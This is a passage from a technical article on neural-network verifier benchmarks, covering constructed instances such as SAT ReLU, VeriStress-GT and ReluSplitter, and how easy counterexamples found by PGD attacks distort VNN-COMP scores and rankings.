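Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark takes its known answers from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables and between one and five times as many clauses. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", and an assignment satisfies the formula only if it makes every clause true. The property file describes a counterexample, so a satisfiable formula becomes a violated property and an unsatisfiable one becomes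 a property that holds.

Take the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". It is false only when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$. One neuron can detect this case:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, $h$ is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The first output can then be $y_1 = 1 - h$. A longer formula has one such $h$ for each clause, and $y_1$ is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if all clauses are true.

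The verifier may also choose fractions, so the network needs a second output that rejects them:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\right]$$

Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must satisfy both $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. Manino's exact weights may differ, but this encoding has the size he gives, with one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable.

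| Input $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | No, the clause is false |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | No, the values are fractions |

The encoding guarantees the answer but does not make a counterexample hard to find. A random clause on three different variables rules out one eighth of all assignments. With 20 variables and 20 clauses, about 7% of assignments satisfy a random formula on average, so a tool that guesses zeros and ones will soon succeed. With 80 clauses, the average falls to about one in 44,000. This helps explain why simple searches found most of the violations in 2026.

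Half of the properties in SAT ReLU hold, so a tool cannot do well by always giving the same answer or by refusing to prove anything. The 2025 version of SoundnessBench lacked this safeguard.

### Networks that are robust by construction

Researchers can also build instances whose properties are known to hold. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes VeriStress-GT, a framework from David Troxell and colleagues that generates networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument. The framework has nine types of construction, and the team tested 225 instances.

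One type uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be inactive. In a version with a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, the margin is

$$m(x) = \max\{\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1 + x),\; \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1 - x)\}$$

The inputs to the two ReLUs always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. The margin is therefore never below 0.1, and the property holds. But each ReLU is unstable, and a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both outputs being zero. It can prove only that the margin is at least zero, which isn't enough. The full instances take the minimum over up to 128 such pairs.

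Another construction passes the image through layers that each shrink any change to it. If each of ten layers shrinks a change by at least 10%, an initial change of 0.02 is at most 0.007 at the end. The designers then give the correct class a lead too large for such a change to overcome.

For 53 of the 225 instances, the label depends partly on numerical computation. In 31 cases the team used an optimisation solver to compute the exact critical radius of a small network and set ε just below it, sometimes at 99.99% of it. This close to the boundary, the label is only as reliable as the solver's arithmetic. The other 22 instances use polynomial networks. The team searched each box from 50 random starting points for an input where the margin is zero, and kept the instance if it found none. A failed search, like a failed attack, is not a proof. α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of these 22 properties,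 so at most six depend on the search alone.

The team ran five verifiers on a server without graphics processors, with ten minutes per instance:

| Verifier | Proved | False violations | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

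Instances with known answers can be easy here too. All five verifiers proved all 50 instances with shrinking layers, which make up 22% of the set. The verifiers' results differed more on the other types. PyRAT proved all 14 instances with paired neurons, while nnenum proved none. On the 31 instances close to the critical radius, NeuralSAT proved 27, nnenum 24 and α,β-CROWN 19.

Three verifiers reported eight violations that do not exist. The team attributes many of them to numerical tolerances, since several verifiers made this mistake when ε was 99.9% of the critical radius.

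These 225 instances cannot reveal a false proof, because a program that always answered "holds" would get every one right. The team found a false proof only after separately building violated instances, with ε above the exact critical radius. One verifier, which the paper does not name, checked the rival classes in turn but kept only the last result. If an image could be pushed into the first rival class but not the last, the verifier reported that the property held. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

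### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell's team also wanted to explain why a verifier runs out of time. Its Difficulty Profile describes each instance with five numbers that do not depend on any particular verifier:

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Minimum margin | The lowest margin among sampled inputs |
| Relative gap | How far a crude guaranteed bound lies below that margin |
| Unstable fraction | The share of neurons that the verifier cannot treat as linear |
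| Local complexity | How many different gradients the samples have, on a logarithmic scale |
| Effective dimension | How many input coordinates the margin depends on |

The crude bound comes from interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. If the lowest sampled margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −9.5, the relative gap is (0.5 + 9.5)/0.5 = 20. The effective dimension averages the following ratio over the samples, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin:

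$$\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

For the gradient (3, 0, 0, 0) the ratio is 9/9 = 1, because only one coordinate matters. For (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 16/4 = 4. The actual formulas add a small constant to the denominators to avoid division by zero.

If the minimum margin is negative, sampling has already found a counterexample, so the profile would also flag a violation that random testing finds easily. The other four components mostly describe how hard a proof is.

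The team also computed the profile for two older competition benchmarks. On the handwritten-digit benchmark mnistfc, the last 16 instances had relative gaps of at least 200,000, which suggests that very loose bounds were the main obstacle. On OVAL21, seven instances that at most two verifiers could solve had effective dimensions above 1,000. The unstable fraction had little effect on timeouts when the effective dimension was small.

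These are associations, and the team does not claim that the five numbers fully predict run time. The numbers are still more useful to developers than a list of timeouts, because a loose bound and a high effective dimension require different improvements.

### ReluSplitter: the same function in a harder form

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites the network of an existing instance. The new network computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to verify.

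A small example shows how this can work. Suppose the margin is $m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x + 1/4$ for $x$ between 1 and 3. The input to the ReLU is always positive, so the ReLU simply returns $x$, the margin is always 1/4, and CROWN proves the property at once. For any $x \ge 0$, though, the ReLU can also be written as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x) + 2$$

Both ReLUs on the right are unstable, because their inputs change sign at $x = 2$. CROWN now has to bound them separately. Even with the best slope, its lower bound for the margin is −1/4, so the proof fails until the verifier splits the problem at $x = 2$.

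The rewriting does not make an easy violation harder to find. The old and new networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same counterexamples. Apart from rounding and isolated points such as $x = 2$, they also have the same gradients, so PGD takes the same steps on both. ReluSplitter makes true properties harder to prove, and it may slow down a verifier that needs branch and bound to find a counterexample its attack missed.

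*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* points out that a rewritten instance inherits its label from the original. If it is unknown whether the original property holds, the rewritten instance has no known answer either.

The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites instances from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, where simple attacks find many of the violations. The 2026 edition had 120 instances with 20 properties and 104 networks, which would fit 20 original instances plus five rewritten versions of each. If so, one easy violation among the originals would produce six easy instances, or 5% of the benchmark. A designer can avoid this with little compute by attacking the originals before rewriting them.

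### Do artificial networks matter?

People want to verify image classifiers and aircraft controllers, and few need guarantees about networks trained on random points with random labels. A verifier could do well on constructed instances and poorly on its users' networks, or the reverse.

SoundnessBench responds with a comparison to fuzzing, a standard way of testing software with artificial inputs. These inputs need not look realistic, because their purpose is to expose bugs. The paper also argues that large networks would make the test worse, since many verifiers would time out or fail to load them without revealing any errors. The small networks are already hard enough, since no verifier proved more than 32.5% of the ordinary properties on those with two convolutional layers.

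This is a convincing defence of bug testing. The pooling error was in the code that computes bounds, so it could also have produced false proofs on a real classifier with the same kind of layer. Manino makes a similar case for SAT ReLU, arguing that verifiers may contain bugs like any other program.

The argument is weaker when people use the same instances to rank verifiers. Troxell's team presents its constructions as controlled experiments that isolate one source of difficulty at a time. That is useful to a developer testing a new way of splitting problems. But the order of the tools changed when the team ran them on older benchmarks. Marabou came fourth of five on the constructed instances but first on OVAL21, where it solved 20 of 30. α,β-CROWN came first on the constructed instances and third on OVAL21, where it solved 15. Marabou's total on the constructed instances is low partly because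 it could not process some of the networks, so the comparison does not purely measure how well the tools prove properties.

Developers can also adapt a tool to the artificial structure. SobolBox has a search mode for binary inputs that suits SAT ReLU, but rounding inputs to 0 or 1 does not help with photographs. The objection applies less to ReluSplitter, because its networks compute the same functions as the originals, but the unstable neurons it adds are artificial. A developer could raise a tool's score by writing a routine that recognises and merges these neurons, but the routine would not help on networks that ReluSplitter had not rewritten.

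## How much easy violations change scores and rankings

An easy violation affects the scores even if every tool finds it. VNN-COMP divides each tool's points by the best tool's points, so giving every tool the same number of extra points narrows the gaps between their scores.

### The effect of normalisation

Suppose that every tool finds the same $e$ easy violations on a benchmark, that there are no other violations, and that tool $i$ proves $u_i$ properties. Each answer earns 10 points, so the tens cancel and the benchmark score is

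$$100 \times \frac{e + u_i}{e + u_{\max}}$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of properties that any tool proves. If an easy violation is worth only a fraction $w$ of a proof, $we$ replaces $e$. Under the 2021 rule, $w$ was 0.1.

Take a tool that proves 20 properties and a rival that proves 40. The rival always scores 100, and the weaker tool scores:

| Easy violations | Full value ($w = 1$) | One point each ($w = 0.1$) |
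|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 75 | 55 |
| 160 | 90 | 64 |

The weaker tool proves half as many instances as the stronger one in every row, but it finishes only 10 points behind when there are 160 easy violations and each counts at full value.

The gap between any two tools on a benchmark is $100(u_i - u_j)/(we + u_{\max})$, so easy violations shrink all the gaps by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. They can still change the overall ranking, because it sums scores across benchmarks. Suppose tool A proves 40 properties on a first benchmark and 30 on a second, while tool B proves 20 and 40. With no violations, A wins 175 to 150. If the first benchmark also has 160 easy violations, B's score there rises from 50 to 90, which cuts A's lead on that benchmark from 50 points to 10. B's 25-point lead on the second benchmark is unchanged, so B wins overall, 190 to 175.

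Easy violations lower the score of a tool that misses them. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple and nnenum each proved 21 properties on the CORA benchmark, but SuperSimple found 126 violations and nnenum found one. SuperSimple scored 96.7 and nnenum 14.5. If each violation had earned one point, the scores would have been 89.1 and 56.0.

A discount has no effect if every solved instance is an easy violation, because $w$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. On three of the six benchmarks in the 2026 extended track, tools found violations but proved nothing. If all of those violations are easy, awarding one point each instead of 10 would leave every score on these benchmarks the same. Only removing instances or adding true properties would change the scores.

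### Proofs and violations in 2025

The published totals show whether tools differ more in proofs or in violations. In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances, of which 1,082 were SAT (the property is violated) and 1,493 were UNSAT (the property holds). The table uses the counts that Kaulen and colleagues report under exact checking of counterexamples, and its percentages compare each tool with α,β-CROWN.

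| Tool | SAT | Share of α,β-CROWN's | UNSAT | Share of α,β-CROWN's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 100% | 1,493 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 98% | 1,382 | 93% |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 94% | 1,074 | 72% |
| CORA | 946 | 87% | 926 | 62% |
| nnenum | 786 | 73% | 810 | 54% |
| NNV | 354 | 33% | 747 | 50% |
| SobolBox | 317 | 29% | 1,122 | 75% |

The four verifiers ranked below α,β-CROWN trail it by more on proofs than on violations. PyRAT, for example, found 64 fewer violations than α,β-CROWN and proved 419 fewer properties. NNV and SobolBox trail by more on violations, though SobolBox's UNSAT answers are not proofs.

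The safeNLP benchmark has a large influence on these totals. It supplied 647 of α,β-CROWN's 1,082 violations, or 60%, but only 29% of its proofs. The pattern is the same but weaker on the other benchmarks, where PyRAT found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN and proved 70% as many properties. For the verifier CORA, the figures are 69% and 55%. The totals also depend on how many benchmarks a team entered, which ranged from nine for SobolBox to all 16 for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

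The totals do not show how many of the SAT instances were easy. Most tools found most of the violations, which suggests that many were easy, but the 64 that PyRAT missed could have been among the hardest in the competition. Separating easy violations from hard ones requires running a tool with a simple attack on the same instances as the verifiers.

### SuperSimple in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered such a tool, SuperSimple, in 2026. It runs a PGD attack and, if that fails, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, without branch and bound.

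Kaulen designed it as a baseline for teaching and for the competition. It shows how much a user can achieve without a specialised verifier or a large computer, and it can reveal verifiers that waste time on simple questions. It also identifies benchmarks that no longer distinguish between modern verifiers, because a simple tool solves almost all of their instances.

SuperSimple placed ninth of 13 in the regular track, with a score of 665.3 against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. It found 1,007 violations, 85% of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The table covers the 16 benchmarks on which SuperSimple settled at least one instance.

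| Benchmark | SAT, SuperSimple | SAT, α,β-CROWN | UNSAT, SuperSimple | UNSAT, α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 | 76.2 |
| CORA | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 | 96.7 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 | 49.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 | 19.7 |
| SAT ReLU | 34 | 50 | 31 | 50 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 | 20.6 |
| malbeware | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 | 99.3 |
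| ReluSplitter | 24 | 24 | 28 | 96 | 43.3 |
| challenging_certified_training_2026 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 | 28.9 |
| dist_shift | 8 | 8 | 53 | 64 | 84.7 |
| cersyve | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 50.0 |
| linearizenn | 1 | 1 | 14 | 59 | 25.0 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 | 20.8 |
| ml4acopf | 0 | 6 | 17 | 62 | 25.0 |
| nn4sys | 0 | 0 | 26 | 194 | 13.4 |
| yolo | 0 | 0 | 8 | 66 | 12.1 |

On eight of these benchmarks, SuperSimple found as many violations as α,β-CROWN. It did not match α,β-CROWN's number of proofs on any, although it came within one on malbeware. It proved no instances on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, partly because the benchmarks' designers had removed the instances that CROWN could prove. On SAT ReLU, 14 wrong answers cancelled the points for 65 correct ones.

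About half of SuperSimple's overall score came from violations, so a version that ran PGD and never attempted a proof would have kept about that much. Splitting each benchmark score in proportion to the points for violations and proofs gives 336 for violations and 329 for proofs.

SuperSimple's count probably understates the number of easy violations. α,β-CROWN found 95 violations on the eight benchmarks where SuperSimple settled no instances. SobolBox's black-box search found 43 violations on four of these benchmarks, including all 12 on TLLVerifyBench and all 17 on an aircraft-maintenance benchmark. SuperSimple more likely failed to process those networks or ran out of time than failed to find the violations. It ran on a machine without a graphics processor, while most competing tools had one.

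Easy proofs also narrow the gaps between tools. On malbeware and dist_shift, most of SuperSimple's points came from proofs that needed only bound propagation. If each violation earned one point, its malbeware score would fall only from 99.3 to 99.2. A rule that discounts easy violations therefore makes little difference on a benchmark whose true properties are also easy to prove.

### safeNLP with discounted violations

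safeNLP is the best benchmark to rescore, because two tools settled every instance and all 662 violations are easy for SuperSimple's PGD attack. The last two columns below are a recalculation from the published counts, not official scores.

| Tool | Proofs | Violations | Official score | One point per violation | No points per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
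| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 86.8 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 83.2 | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 83.1 | 66.5 | 61.7 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 76.2 | 46.9 | 38.5 |
| N2v | 161 | 644 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 38.5 |
| ACT | 139 | 585 | 67.0 | 40.8 | 33.3 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 203 | 18.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

SuperSimple proved 39% as many properties as the winners but officially scored 76.2. If each violation earned one point, its score would fall to 46.9, much closer to its share of the proofs. PyRAT, a strong prover, would lose only about three points under the same change.

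The order barely changes. NNV and CORA swap places because CORA proved four more properties and found six fewer violations. In general, a tool with more proofs and fewer violations moves ahead once

$$w < \frac{\text{difference in proofs}}{\text{difference in violations}}$$

For NNV and CORA the threshold is 4/6, so CORA leads whenever a violation is worth less than 6.7 points.

Because violations earn full points, a tool can raise its score by improving its attack, as NNV has done since 2025. Its safeNLP score rose from 32.2 to 83.2 in a year. It proved 254 properties, up from 172, and found 645 violations, up from 176. The additional violations account for 85% of the extra points. If each violation had earned one point, NNV's score would have risen from 38.1 to 65.8, a gain of 28 points instead of 51.

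### The overall ranking with a discount

The same calculation works for more of the 2026 regular track. SuperSimple found all or all but one of the known violations on each of nine benchmarks: safeNLP, CORA, CIFAR-100, malbeware, ReluSplitter, challenging_certified_training_2026, dist_shift, cersyve and linearizenn. The 900 violations it found on them are about three quarters of all those known in the track.

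The last column below counts every violation on these nine benchmarks as easy and awards one point for it. The penalties and the other 15 benchmarks are unchanged. This introduces a small error because any violation that SuperSimple missed on the nine benchmarks also counts as easy.

| Tool | SAT | UNSAT | Official score | Score with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 2,344.0 | 2,344.0 |
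| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 2,278.6 | 2,274.9 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 1,813.6 | 1,775.5 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 1,725.5 | 1,723.6 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 1,149.5 | 1,080.0 |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1,055.5 | 1,037.7 |
| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 1,000.5 | 968.6 |
| N2v | 1,045 | 632 | 984.5 | 855.3 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 665.3 | 529.0 |
| ACT | 759 | 799 | 650.3 | 607.0 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 489.3 | 530.1 |
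| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 450.8 | 385.4 |

The first eight places do not change. ACT overtakes SuperSimple, and nnenum draws level with it. The thirteenth tool, Agate, scores zero either way.

The scores change more than the rankings. SuperSimple loses 136 points, a fifth of its total, and N2v loses 129. N2v, a new Python successor to NNV that also uses PGD, found more violations than NeuralSAT but proved fewer than half as many properties. nnenum gains 41 points, mostly because finding only one violation on the CORA benchmark now lowers its score less. The formula predicts this pattern, since full points for easy violations help tools with a good attack and few proofs. The rescored 2021 ACAS Xu results show the same pattern.

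Rankings within a benchmark change more often than the overall ranking. On CIFAR-100, NNV came sixth with 93 proofs and 12 violations, behind Bright (89 proofs, 33 violations) and PyRAT (88 proofs, 31 violations). When easy violations are discounted, NNV moves up to fourth, ahead of both. Many such changes don't affect the overall ranking, which adds up scores from 24 benchmarks, because the gaps between most neighbouring tools are wide.

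This discount leaves out ACAS Xu, SAT ReLU and TinyImageNet. SuperSimple found most of the violations there too, but the published counts do not show which ones each of the other tools found. Discounting them would further lower the scores of weak provers, but it would be unlikely to change the first two places, because α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck lead the other tools in both proofs and violations.

Wrong answers had a larger effect near the top of the rankings. NeuralSAT settled 963 safeNLP instances correctly but scored zero on the benchmark because of 86 wrong answers. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored 89.2 there and 1,814.7 overall, just enough to take third place from PyRAT. In 2025, the choice between exact and tolerant checking of counterexamples determined which of NNV and nnenum ranked higher. The rules for which answers count as correct can therefore affect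 final places more than the value of an easy violation does.

### Ranking verifiers by proofs alone

Outside the competition, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 38 for CIFAR-10 and 41 for MNIST. They checked 100 images per network and used each tool's default settings, as a typical user would. The main analysis used a perturbation radius of 0.012. CPU tools had an hour per instance. When the researchers compared all eight tools directly, they gave the GPU tools about 77 seconds, so that each run cost the same.

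König and colleagues report violations and proofs separately, and also repeat the comparison with proofs alone. They explain that several verifiers search for counterexamples mainly to stop early, so the instances that remain after excluding violations show how well a tool can establish robustness.

Given the full hour, the three GPU-based tools settled 2,364 of 2,500 instances between them on CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU neurons, and 96% of these were violations. On the MNIST networks, they settled 2,308, but only 6% were violations.

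Ranking the tools by proofs changes the order on CIFAR-10 considerably:

| Verifier | Instances settled | Place | Properties proved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 2,217 | 1 | 86 | 1 |
| β-CROWN | 1,819 | 2 | 61 | 2 |
| MN-BaB | 1,622 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Neurify | 915 | 4 | 20 | 4 (tied) |
| VeriNet | 841 | 5 | 20 | 4 (tied) |
| Marabou | 400 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| BaBSB | 307 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| nnenum | 76 | 8 | 26 | 3 |

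The top two stay in place, as they do in the 2026 competition. MN-BaB falls from third to sixth, and nnenum rises from last to third. Under VNN-COMP's benchmark scoring, MN-BaB would get 73 for all its answers and 19 for its proofs alone. On MNIST, where violations are rare, only nnenum and VeriNet change rank, swapping third and fourth place.

Third and sixth place on CIFAR-10 differ by only ten proofs across 2,500 instances. The order is nearly the same across nine perturbation radii from 0.004 to 0.04, where nnenum proved 223 properties and MN-BaB proved 144. But these runs used the same networks, so they are not independent evidence.

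Rankings also depend on whether a tool can run the networks. The tools that used CPUs failed on many CIFAR-10 networks because they could not handle the networks' structure, and nnenum often exceeded its 3 GB memory limit. When a tool cannot load a network from this dataset, the instances it misses are mostly violations, because there were few properties to prove. nnenum's jump from last to third is therefore partly due to which networks it could run.

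Some of the violations were clearly easy. On a CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling layers, MN-BaB settled 64 instances in an average of 0.008 seconds each, and all 64 were violations. No other tool settled any instance in that category, so MN-BaB looked like the only verifier that could handle it, even though it produced no proofs there.

Counting only proofs also discards hard violations. On the MNIST networks with ReLU neurons, across all nine radii, VeriNet accounted for 24% of the instances that exactly one of the eight verifiers settled. When König and colleagues counted only proofs, VeriNet's share fell to zero. Its unique answers were therefore violations that the other seven verifiers did not find within their time limits.

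## Whether an attack can tell easy instances from hard ones

Ranking verifiers by proofs alone discards hard violated instances along with easy ones. To discount only the easy ones, organisers need an attack that finds counterexamples for those and not for the hard ones. But an attack may fail because it is poorly suited to the network rather than because the instance is hard.

In 2021, randgen, the random tester behind the one-point rule, found 33 violations. DNNF's PGD found 55, and the verifiers α,β-CROWN and ERAN found 177 each. These totals are not like for like, because randgen has results on only four benchmarks and DNNF on five. The table breaks down the counts that Bak and colleagues report, with a dash where a tool has no entry:

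| Benchmark | randgen | DNNF | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 28 | 41 | 47 |
| marabou-cifar10 | 1 | 2 | 52 |
| cifar2020 (unscored) | 2 | – | 42 |
| mnistfc | – | 7 | 21 |
| verivital | – | 1 | 7 |
| nn4sys | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| oval21 and eran | – | – | 3 |

Outside ACAS Xu, randgen found five violations and α,β-CROWN found 130, so the discount hardly applied there. DNNF's results are less consistent. On four of its benchmarks, it found 53 violations and α,β-CROWN found 80, but on marabou-cifar10 it found only two and α,β-CROWN found 52.

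### marabou-cifar10

The team behind the verifier Marabou built this benchmark from three small CIFAR-10 classifiers with between 2,568 and 10,528 ReLU neurons. Its description mentions no robust training. Each property requires that no image in the box be classified as one particular wrong class, the next one in the list of ten. The two radii, 0.012 and 0.024, are about 3/255 and 6/255, which is large for networks without robust training. At five minutes per instance, the six-hour cap allowed at most 72 instances.

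| Tool | Proofs | Violations | Times fastest | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 52 | 52 | 625 | 100.0 |
| ERAN | 0 | 52 | 51 | 613 | 98.1 |
| OVAL | 0 | 53 | 44 | 611 | 97.8 |
| VeriNet | 0 | 52 | 16 | 543 | 86.9 |
| Marabou | 0 | 29 | 0 | 281 | 45.0 |
| DNNF | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1.8 |
| randgen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Because randgen found only one violation, nearly all the others earned 10 points. α,β-CROWN's total breaks down into one proof, 51 full-value violations, one easy violation and 52 speed bonuses:

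$$1 \times 10 + 51 \times 10 + 1 + 52 \times 2 = 625$$

The 51 full-value violations and their bonuses account for 612 of the 625 points. VeriNet found as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but finished 82 points behind. Speed bonuses account for 72 of those points, and α,β-CROWN's single proof accounts for the other 10. The ranking of the top four tools therefore depended mostly on how fast they found counterexamples.

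An attack that found all the violations would have changed the scores considerably, but not the overall order of the leading tools. At a flat one point per violation, α,β-CROWN would have 64 points, OVAL 53, and ERAN and VeriNet 52 each. The three runners-up would have 81 to 83 percent of the top score, and α,β-CROWN's single proof would account for most of its lead.

It is unclear whether these violations were easy, because Bak and colleagues do not record whether an attack or branch and bound found each one. VNN-COMP's published logs list each tool's result and run time for every instance, but not the method it used.

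α,β-CROWN and ERAN each earned the first-place speed bonus on 51 of the violations that randgen missed. The benchmark has at most 72 instances, so they must have tied for first place on at least 32, and probably on about 50. Times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as ties, as did all times below one second. Two different programs would rarely finish a long branch-and-bound search within 0.2 seconds of each other, so most of the tied answers probably took less than a second.

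The tool descriptions are further evidence of this. OVAL used a momentum version of the gradient attack, VeriNet used a gradient-based local search, and ERAN could run PGD before attempting a proof. Marabou's description mentions no attack, and it found only 29 violations.

This makes it hard to explain why DNNF found only two violations. Slow hardware is not enough of a reason, because VeriNet also ran without a graphics processor and found 52. Bak and colleagues do not list DNNF's steps, restarts or loss function, and they do not discuss the result. The written rule arguably allowed either attack to be used for the labels. Labels based on DNNF's PGD would have left almost all of these violations at full value, while those based on OVAL's attack would probably have discounted most of them.

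### Loss functions and vanishing gradients

A gradient attack needs a slope to follow, and the choice of loss can remove it. Many attacks use cross-entropy, which first converts the network's scores into probabilities. With two classes and a lead of $m$ for the correct one, the size of the gradient with respect to each score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^m}$$

The gradient is 0.12 for a lead of 2 and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for a lead of 20. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny value does no harm. But once the lead passes roughly 100, single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stops moving. A loss equal to the lead avoids this problem because its gradient with respect to the scores is always the same size.

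*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, tested attacks with ε set to 255/255. This lets an attack turn any image into any other, so a counterexample is certain to exist and every attack should succeed. Yet a momentum attack with cross-entropy loss failed on 16% of the images for one network. The researchers attribute this to gradient masking, meaning that the network's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though counterexamples exist. A benchmark designer who relied on this attack would have labelled those images as hard.

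Masking can occur even in networks that were not designed to deceive. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work showing that TRADES, a standard robust training method, can cause masking at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

### Steps, restarts and seeds

More computation helps only if the attack can succeed from a new starting point. Suppose each restart succeeds with probability 1%. Five restarts then find a counterexample 5% of the time, 100 restarts find one 63% of the time, and 10,000 almost always find one. Restart budgets can differ by a factor of 100 even within one verifier. The α,β-CROWN settings that MathWorks lists for ACAS Xu use 10,000 PGD restarts, while zhouxingshi's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* uses 100 for the power-grid benchmark.

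Attacks are most likely to miss a counterexample when ε is just above the critical radius, where the violating region is small. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with exact calculations of the critical radius, the smallest change that produces a counterexample. PGD usually succeeded when this change was small relative to ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the change approached ε. PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii, even when the smallest change was the same.

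Some evidence suggests that an attack's easy/hard labels can be stable. *MemLoss* (2025) attacked a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, and 40 steps of PGD left 52.23% of images correctly classified. Adding steps or restarts lowered this figure only slightly. For a network like this, changing the seed or the exact attack budget would change few labels.

A different attack may still find more violated instances. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers used its four combined attacks to retest more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. If robust accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, a filter using the original attack would keep 50 of every 100 images, and the new attack would find violations in ten of those. Variety among attacks therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of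 restarts, but the test in *MemLoss* increased only the effort of PGD.

### The same attack from different libraries

Even implementations of the same attack can give different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. It compared the size of the change each attack needed with the smallest change found by any of the attacks.

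Their optimality score is based on the area under a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. If the smallest known adversarial changes to two correctly classified images are 1/255 and 3/255, an attack that finds changes of 2/255 and 3/255 respectively scores 50%. Its average change is 2.5/255, which is halfway between the best known average of 2/255 and the 3/255 at which the score is zero.

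APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation size measured as the sum of all changes to an image, its original implementation scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART's version made five restarts instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, with size measured as the largest change to any value, the original scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library, which used a different loss function, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash.

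These scores overstate how often labels would differ at a fixed ε. If the best attack needs a change of 2/255 and a weaker one needs 3/255, both fail at 1/255 and both succeed at 4/255. Their results differ only for radii between 2/255 and 3/255, but designers looking for challenging instances tend to choose radii in that range.

No implementation reached 100%, so even the best attack missed some small perturbations that others found. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises users to audit an attack's code before relying on it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to configuration and implementation.

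### Attacks that use branch and bound

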